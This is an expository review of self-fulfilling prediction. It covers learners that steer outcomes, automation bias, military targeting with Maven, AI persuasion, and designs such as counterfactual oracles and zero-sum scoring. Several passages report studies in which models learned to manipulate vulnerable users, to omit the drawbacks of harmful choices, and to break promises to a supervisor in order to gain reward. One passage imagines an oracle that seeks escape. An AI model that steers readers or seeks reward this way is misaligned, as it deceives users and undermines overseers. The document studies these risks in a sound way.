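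Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, can make the same mistake by itself. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. Krueger and colleagues chose starting conditions to produce this result, and without those conditions it always learned not to cooperate. The bank-run model doesn't keep running scores, but a forecaster that kept one for each kind of forecast, and changed its forecasts only slowly, might similarly credit today's forecast with the calm that yesterday's had produced.

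Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article the current user would click, and the service used the prediction to choose the top article on the page. Users became more interested in whatever they saw there, and those who liked it visited more often. The audience therefore changed under any training method. To test whether selection would make it change more, the researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, both with and without replacing the least accurate learners every ten steps.

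With selection, accuracy rose faster, and so did the drift in who visited and what they liked. Greater accuracy might itself cause more drift, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners of equal accuracy. Learners under selection caused more drift than equally accurate learners without it when accuracy was above 60 percent, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive, which is a reason to worry about much more capable ones. However, the pattern held only for some settings of the simulation, such as when the mix of users changed faster than each user's interests.

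Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the future easier to predict, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the simple tests this reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary training, although in the game a population of ten still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when the program compared its members after every step. In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the drift when combined with selection, and without selection it mainly made learning worse. The copies had developed different audiences, so what a learner had learned in one no longer fit the next. Context swapping would also be hard to use with banks. A developer could rotate several versions of the model among groups of banks, but the method assumes that the groups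 don't influence each other, and a run on one bank frightens depositors at the rest.

Most developers select much less intensely than this. They might choose the best of three versions twice a year, rather than replace a fifth of a large population every few steps. In the game, population-based training produced cooperation only when populations were large enough and intervals short enough. But a learner in these tests could discover the strategy only by chance, whereas a single comparison is enough to select a version that is already alarmist.

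### Language models that learn from their effects

Companies already update some language models based on what users do with their outputs. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, who worked on the coding tool Cursor, describe a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next action. Cursor displays the prediction if the model is confident enough, and the programmer can press a key to accept it. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor used reinforcement learning to train it on which suggestions people accepted or rejected, and released new versions throughout the day. Cursor reported that one retrained version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Cursor describes a similar cycle, which takes about five hours, for Composer, a coding model that works as an agent.

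Tab's output is a prediction, but its training rewards acceptance, and showing a suggestion helps cause the programmer to accept it. A programmer may accept a passable line of code that they would never have typed. The model gets the same reward whether it foresaw what the programmer was going to do or changed it. The published figures are what we would expect if the model had learned when not to suggest anything, but they don't show whether it also made programmers more predictable.

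Researchers have studied parts of this loop separately. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait becomes stronger when each generation of a language model trains on the previous generation's outputs. They gave each initial model one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or pessimism about Nvidia shares. When the models trained on documents that their predecessors had written, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs. In similar runs with chat answers, small changes could reverse the result. Superstitious optimism grew when the initial model had trained on 24 examples of it, but nearly vanished with 26. When traits grew, the models usually became less coherent, and one ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

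The results were different when Roe and colleagues trained models to prefer the latest generation's answers to those of the original model. Traits reliably grew if each round continued from the last round's parameters, but mostly didn't if each round restarted from the original model. For a self-updating predictor, this is a reason to retrain from scratch each time. It is only indirect evidence about steering, though, because these experiments had no readers. The outputs changed the next generation's training data but nothing in the world that the model had to predict.

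*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) adds readers in a theoretical model. Outputs shape what users like, users' preferences determine which outputs are kept, and the next generation trains on those outputs. This resembles the news simulation, with people's choices replacing the selection program.

The evidence of steering is much stronger when training rewards outcomes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and gave the model's later replies higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks because this greatly increased the share of users who went ahead, which raised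 its later score.

Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic. But in a setting modelled on therapy, they found that a model could learn to manipulate vulnerable users while treating everyone else normally, even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. The starting model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly every setting, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

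Reinforcement learning can also make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect, because a model that pursues high scores behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the intended behaviour earns the highest scores. To test for it, the researchers trained two copies of each model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

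Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. Some copies of each version learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and others learned that it rewarded honesty. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that finishing was rewarded, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that honesty was. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

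The same trend appeared in choices that have nothing to do with honesty, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference during training, though the increase varied a lot between tasks. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the results changed comparatively little. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

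If a forecaster learned to seek reward in this way, it would have a reason to publish whatever forecast it expected to score best, including one that came true only because people read it. But o3 was trained by reinforcement learning on completed tasks. Its behaviour is therefore good evidence about forecasters trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes, but weak evidence about those trained only to match a record of past events.

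### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model purely to predict, let readers react to its forecasts, retrained it on the results and checked whether it began to steer. Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of feedback loop, but with tiny learners. The learner in their simplest test had only two adjustable parameters and could not represent the effects of its predictions. A language model has been trained on text about bank runs and self-fulfilling prophecies, and could infer that an alarming forecast would be easy to get right because it would help cause the outcome. Gradient descent might therefore produce no steering in the simple test but still produce it in a large model. A counterargument is that the training signal is the same in both cases, and that knowing how to steer gives a model no reason to do it.

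An experiment could separate these views. In the example of the shaky banks, the sign of steering would be a forecast that stayed above 63.3 percent and close to 70, even though the outcomes kept showing it to be too high. An increase in accuracy after deployment would not be enough, because predictions can affect outcomes even when the system never updates. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a five-round experiment with 201 people in which a system that never updated changed what people chose, and so how accurate its predictions were. A change in the forecasts would not be enough either, since an honest forecaster also adapts to its readers.

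Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to train one copy of a forecaster on documents in which alarming forecasts cause bank runs, and another on documents in which they prompt a rescue. They could then compare each copy's forecasts with the honest ones for its simulated depositors. They could also vary the updating, with some copies retraining every round, some updating continuously, and some competing on accuracy in use. If only the competing copies learned to steer, banning that kind of competition would remove much of the danger. If the others did too, consequence-invariant training would not be enough to prevent steering.

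## What people do with predictions, and what harm follows

The bank examples assumed that depositors react strongly to forecasts. A predictor that had learned to steer outcomes would do little damage if people mostly ignored its output, but its lack of actuators would hardly matter if they carried out every suggestion. Real users fall somewhere in between. How much they act on the output matters even when the predictor is honest and accurate, because a correct answer can also lead to harm.

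### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

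| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of their ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. A real product that was wrong on 30 percent of cases might soon lose its users' trust, so we can't infer from these figures how often radiologists make such mistakes at work.

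*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a similar experiment in pathology. Medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25 percent of a tissue sample, and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct answer in the other 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments. The 7 percent looks much lower than the mammogram result partly because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. By the same count, wrong suggestions caused the radiologists to misrate roughly 11 to 18 percent of the last 40 images.

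Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did. One group was given answers without errors, while the other was given answers in which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. Physicians who received the flawed answers scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

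Other studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs. People may therefore defer less when they know the subject and care about the answer. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report* describes, participants were also less likely to correct an AI's mistake when doing so took extra work.

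Some evidence from real clinics is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without help from a chatbot. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. But we can't tell from the average similarity of the notes what physicians did the few times the chatbot was wrong.

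### Approving targets in minutes

Soldiers may be better than civilians at judging when to trust a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability more closely than the public's did.

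Rejecting correct advice can be as deadly as following wrong advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Requiring a person to make the decision guards against the machine's errors but exposes people to human error.

The US military's Maven Smart System uses computer vision and combined data to identify targets, and passes the results to commanders. If an officer approves each strike, Maven has no actuator in the narrow sense, but it still changes how quickly people decide. Before 2026, an American unit of twenty people used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that needed more than two thousand support staff. In the war against Iran, which began in February 2026, US commanders reportedly used it to get information in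 minutes that once took hours or days.

Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A single officer could hardly check anything at that pace, but twenty teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour for each target. To judge whether the targets were properly checked, we would need to know how many officers were working at once and what evidence they saw.

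One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Outlook India there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

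The use of Maven and the deaths at the school are documented, but AI's role in the strike is disputed. The suggested causes could all be true. A system could reason correctly from an outdated database and still propose the wrong building, and the officer who approved the strike would be the last person able to notice the error. Amodei's statement could also be true and still offer little protection.

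Experiments suggest two reasons to worry about quick approval. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts defer to wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger when they did. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. A targeting system that had been right for weeks might therefore get less scrutiny on the day it was wrong. The cadets' good judgement is only limited reassurance, because they were answering a survey for a little course credit.

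Giving operators more time to review each target might not help if the important choice comes earlier. According to early reports about Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants, operators had only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably incorrect, and attribute the way Israel used the system to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. When a commander sets such a level, that one choice partly decides thousands of later cases.

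### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Automation bias is a problem of wrong advice, but a medical prediction model can harm patients even when it predicts well. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They also proved that the harm can make the model appear more accurate.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will live another six months, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefit and treats only those who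 don't.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Suppose also that a therapy makes no difference to survival in the first group but raises it from 20 to 40 percent in the second.

| | Before: all patients get the therapy | After: only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
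| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. With only two possible forecasts, the AUC is the average of two shares: the survivors who had the good forecast and the dead who had the bad one. Before the change, both shares are 60 percent, so the AUC is 0.6. Afterwards they are 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, so the AUC rises to 0.71. The model looks better because twenty more patients with the bad forecast died, which widened the gap in survival between the two forecast groups.

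A calibration check would detect the problem at first, because the model forecast 40 percent survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent of those patients survived. But a failed check is hard to interpret, since a useful model should fail it too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that stays calibrated after doctors start using it has made no difference. Either the doctors are treating the same patients as before, or the treatment had no effect on the patients for whom it changed.

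Retraining makes the harm harder to see. If the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the forecast for fast-growing tumours falls to 20 percent, which is now correct. The model is well calibrated and its AUC is still 0.71, but the patients still don't get the therapy that would help them. In performative prediction, this is called a self-consistent forecast.

Conversely, a model can appear less accurate because it helped patients. Suppose 30 percent of high-risk patients and 10 percent of low-risk patients have heart attacks, and doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their rate. With 100 patients in each group, the drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model.

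The theorem covers a simple case, with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the problem didn't require extreme treatment effects. The policy in the example is plausible, because doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment that they expect to be futile. These results don't show how often real models harm patients in this way.

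*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example of how such a policy could stay in place after the facts behind it change. A hospital denies ECMO, in which a machine does the work of the lungs, to anyone with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. The model predicts a lower chance than that for certain patients who have had stem-cell transplants. Later improvements in ECMO might save them, but the hospital never finds out because it no longer treats them.

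Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which clinicians can see a model's predictions and comparing patient outcomes between the two groups. This measures whether the predictions help, which we can't learn from accuracy alone.

### Warnings that changed little

In Wisconsin, years of accurate predictions may have had almost no effect. The state launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to predict whether each public-school pupil in grades five to eight would finish high school on time. The model used more than 40 facts about the pupils and their schools, and staff could look up its predictions online.

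*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly a decade of data. About 97 percent of the pupils the system labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 percent of those it labelled high-risk. To test whether the labels affected graduation, the researchers compared pupils with scores just above and below the cutoff, who were very similar apart from the label. The high-risk label seemed to improve a pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 percent, so the label may have made no difference.

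A plausible reason for this is that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave them no prescriptive guidelines for acting on a score and kept no systematic record of how schools responded. Schools may also have lacked the money or staff to help. Lack of interest doesn't seem to be the explanation, because around two-thirds of districts used the system regularly.

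Schools also learned little from the individual scores that they couldn't have learned from simpler information. Perdomo and colleagues found that using facts about a pupil's school and district would have identified a group equally suitable for extra help. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions about whole schools would offer "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

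Results elsewhere were similar. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned an early warning system to about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, the schools with the system had slightly fewer pupils who were often absent, but no fewer suspensions or low grades.

Wisconsin's reaction function was probably almost flat. The imagined cancer hospital's was steep because a rule turned each forecast directly into a decision about treatment. We therefore learn little from a forecast's accuracy about how much the forecast will change what happens. We also need to know whether its readers can readily act on it. A bank run is particularly dangerous to forecast because any depositor can respond by withdrawing money.

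### Open persuasion and covert steering

A model that outputs text can give arguments for its answers. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

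AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than members of the public did. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after about eight hours of coaching with the same AI and still trailed by 4.1 points.

The advantage seems to come from the quantity of information. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers restricted AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Groups of persuaders that made more factual claims per conversation changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

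AI could also persuade people to give money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with people who had discussed something unrelated.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the average shift due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But even brief persuasion can be enough to make someone withdraw their savings during a scare.

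A much longer experiment found a far smaller effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people who used it for several weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

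The covert campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to shifting support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to a shift of 21 percentage points on the same proposal.

This tenfold difference has two main causes. Many people never encountered the covert arguments, which accounts for a factor of about two. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. The arguments also had little effect on the people who did encounter them, which accounts for a factor of about five. The estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

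The covert arguments were probably weaker because they had to fit into conversations about something else. They had a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If persuasion depends on how many claims a person reads, a passing remark can't have much effect. Timing may also have mattered, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some covert remarks were weeks old.

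A company could tell its chatbot to push harder, but users might notice. Even with this restrained version, users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues also note that the experiment covered only one, little-discussed policy, that participants knew they were in a study, and that the chatbot had instructions but no special training in persuasion. The results are good evidence that a hidden instruction of this kind has little effect in ordinary use, but weaker evidence about what a determined company could do.

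Neither experiment tested a forecaster, and what protected users in the covert experiment might not protect a forecaster's users. A depositor who asks whether a bank is safe has already raised the subject and wants to know the answer. Short answers might protect people more. AI lost its whole advantage over expert humans when it had to write like them, which supports Armstrong's old suggestion of restricting an oracle to very brief replies. A single number leaves even less room for argument, but a depositor who trusts the forecaster may believe the number without one.

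### Correct answers to dangerous questions

Honesty and accuracy protect most users, but they also make a predictor more useful to someone who wants to do harm. Such a user already has a goal and can act on it themselves. They lack only knowledge, which a predictor can supply without an actuator.

Suppose that making some weapon takes five steps and that a novice has a 50 percent chance of getting each one right. The novice would have about a 3 percent chance of completing all five. If a predictor's answers raised the chance at each step to 80 percent, the chance of completing all five would rise to about 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how modest help with each step can greatly increase the overall risk.

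Advice can't replace manual skill, however. If one of the five steps requires such skill, and a novice succeeds at it only one time in twenty with or without advice, the chance of completing all five rises from 0.3 percent to just 2 percent. A model's score on a written biology exam therefore doesn't show how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. A better test would give some novices AI and others only a search engine, then compare how both groups do on a harmless task with similar steps. In a cyber attack, advice can be much closer to action, because the model's answer may itself be a working program.

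Some harms need no technical skill. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasive AI could help people run scams and disinformation campaigns that would once have required many human workers. In a scam, the victim makes the payment, persuaded mostly by the predictor's text.

A guardrail that withholds dangerous answers can reveal them by refusing. Suppose someone asks LawZero's system whether each of twenty procedures for making a toxin would work. It answers that nineteen would almost certainly fail and refuses to answer about the other one. The user now knows which procedure to try. To prevent this, the guardrail would have to refuse all twenty questions, which would also turn away chemists with good reasons to ask.

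## Whether questions can be asked so that influence does no harm

Withholding a forecast prevents both the harm and the good it could do. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to phrase questions, grade answers or choose between answers so that people can read the answers safely. Most of these designs leave the forecast's influence in place and try to ensure that a predictor gains nothing by using it.

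### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deliberately assumed the worst. Their imagined oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape above all else, and can output at least one answer that would lead people to release it. Their main proposal, the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

1. Someone asks about something measurable, such as whether a bank will suffer a run in the next thirty days.
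2. The oracle outputs an answer, and a lottery decides whether to hide it. It hides perhaps one answer in fifty.
3. If the lottery hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.

The oracle can be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the probability of a bank run *given that nobody reads the answer*. It would therefore gain nothing by frightening depositors. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability to do so.

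Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a fixed profit if nobody saw the forecast. If people did see it, the profit was 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For example, if a company would earn 6 with the forecast hidden, the correct hidden forecast is 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true.

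Heitzig objects that a forecast made on the assumption that nobody will read it doesn't describe the reader's situation, because reading it makes the assumption false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the forecast doesn't tell them what will happen now that they have read it.

That is a serious problem for an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn, but it matters less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. If a regulator learns that a run is 30 percent likely when nobody sees the forecast, the forecast is useful because the regulator can act to lower that probability.

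The design also has practical drawbacks. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in fifty is hidden, weekly forecasts for a single bank would yield about one graded answer a year. Grading an answer also requires someone to find out what happened. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, people must test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden from them.

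Answers are also hard to keep hidden. Hudson and Treutlein expect people who don't get to see an important answer to rephrase the question and ask again. The outcome then reflects an answer that people did read, so training again rewards self-fulfilling forecasts. The same problem can arise with two oracles. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices, each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of the other's. The two will agree only on a forecast that comes true when people read it, the kind of forecast the design was supposed to avoid.

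Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the imagined world probably has to be one without powerful AI. A lottery cannot produce such a world to train on, and predictions about it would be of little help with some questions people care about, such as how to regulate advanced AI.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the system's output is immediately deleted. No answers have to be hidden or lost, but the method depends on the predictor handling the assumption correctly. If the assumption contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any number might appear valid. They would therefore have another copy of the predictor check whether revealing the answer could cause harm, without changing the answer.

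### A short list of allowed answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answer can be. The designers write a list of outputs they consider safe, and the oracle picks one. For example, it might predict which company's shares on a stock exchange will do best next week. People act on the answer, and a week later the oracle gets a reward that runs from 1 if its company came first to 0 if it came last, and the episode ends. The reward must not depend on later questions, because a series of individually harmless answers could add up to a dangerous message.

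This limits the total amount of information as well as the length of each answer. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can't, the oracles might coordinate on a 10-bit message that nobody had judged safe.

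The list can work even for questions without an obvious right answer. To find out which research project is most promising, a funder could fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers makes it hard for it to talk someone into releasing it, but even a one-word answer can be a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the oracle is asked which of twenty banks will fail first, depositors may make its answer true by withdrawing their money from the bank it names. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. They consider the worst questions to be those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. Whoever asks the question therefore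 has to know roughly how people will react to each answer.

### Scoring rules that make steering unprofitable

We can change the scoring rule itself. In the newspaper example, the forecaster earned the best quadratic score by announcing a 100 percent chance of a run, even though that announcement made the real chance only 94.6 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for yes-or-no questions, some proper scoring rule makes this kind of error as small as we like, provided we know a limit on how strongly the public reacts.

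Their rule uses an exponential function. One version gives an announcement *p* the expected score

e^(Kp) × (1/K + q − p),

where *q* is the real probability and *K* is a number the designer picks. If the announcement doesn't affect *q*, the best announcement is *q*, so the rule is proper. If the announcement does affect it, then at any best-scoring announcement between 0 and 100 percent,

p − f(p) = f′(p)/K.

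The error is the slope of the reaction function divided by *K*. If the public's reaction moves the real probability by one point for each point announced, the slope is 1, so with *K* = 100 it can cause an error of only one percentage point.

However, this rule penalizes some errors far more than others. With *K* = 100, the penalty for a small error is about 17 million times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained this way might learn almost nothing about events near 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues show that penalties vary enormously under every rule that achieves such accuracy, not only the exponential one.

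With *K* = 100, the newspaper's forecaster scores best by announcing about 91.5 percent, which makes a run about 90.9 percent likely. The forecast is now almost honest, but the bank still probably fails. A mirror-image rule, which penalizes errors more heavily at low probabilities, would lead the forecaster to announce about 9.4 percent and make a run 9.8 percent likely. Both rules are proper and produce nearly honest forecasts, but the choice between them largely determines whether the bank fails.

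With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make a forecaster even nearly honest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the error can't be pushed below a certain size, which grows at least in proportion to the public's reaction when that reaction is weak. Roughly, the exponential rule works because a yes-or-no forecast can only move up or down. With more outcomes, a forecaster may be able to misstate a probability where errors are penalized lightly in order to shift one where they are penalized heavily. A language model's next-word prediction has tens of thousands of possible outcomes, so the exponential rule doesn't solve the problem there.

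Another option is to give up on the best score and aim for a performatively stable forecast, which ordinary retraining often reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some prediction markets have a similar effect. If each trader has only a small influence on the price, none can gain much by steering events, and the market's forecast is nearly self-consistent.

Stability removes the incentive to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another, but the forecast the newspaper ends up with still depends on where training starts. A forecast that results from chance initialization is less worrying than one that serves a hidden goal, but it might harm the depositors about as much.

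### Making forecasters compete

A decision-maker can avoid some of these problems by asking what would happen after each possible response. The regulator asks how likely each rescue plan is to save the bank, instead of whether the bank will fail. The forecast affects the bank only through the regulator's choice of plan, so it has no further effect on the outcome once the question specifies the plan.

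But a forecaster might now lie to influence which plan the regulator picks. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. In the bank's case, suppose plan A has a 50 percent chance of success and plan B has 25 percent. If the forecaster is honest, the regulator picks A, and the forecaster's expected log score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the forecaster says that A has only a 20 percent chance, the regulator picks B, the worse plan, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because B's result is easier to predict.

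Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus its rival's. Steering the regulator towards a predictable plan then raises both scores equally, so the gain cancels out. The regulator takes the more hopeful of the two forecasts for each plan, then picks the plan that looks best. If one forecaster says 20 percent for plan A and the other honestly says 50, the regulator picks A. Before subtraction, the expected scores are −0.92 for the first forecaster and −0.69 for the honest one, so the honest one wins. If both had said 20 percent, either could have gained by switching to the honest 50.

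Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, the regulator picks the best plan in every equilibrium, meaning any situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing its answer while the others keep theirs. Hudson also proves that no scoring rule without this zero-sum form can guarantee this result, unless the rule itself favours some outcomes over others. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to provide the right incentives by accident.

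In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models in a setting that rewarded steering. With ordinary scoring, the models got better at predicting whichever action the simulated user took but worse at predicting actions overall. The user's results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering that a model had already learned.

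This is the most promising of the new scoring schemes, at least for a single decision-maker with a clear list of options. But the list has to be detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order, so the forecast can still influence the meal. The theory also doesn't yet cover forecasters with different information. It is hard to see how a newspaper could use the scheme, since it would have to ask about every possible combination of actions by thousands of depositors.

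### Who picks the forecast

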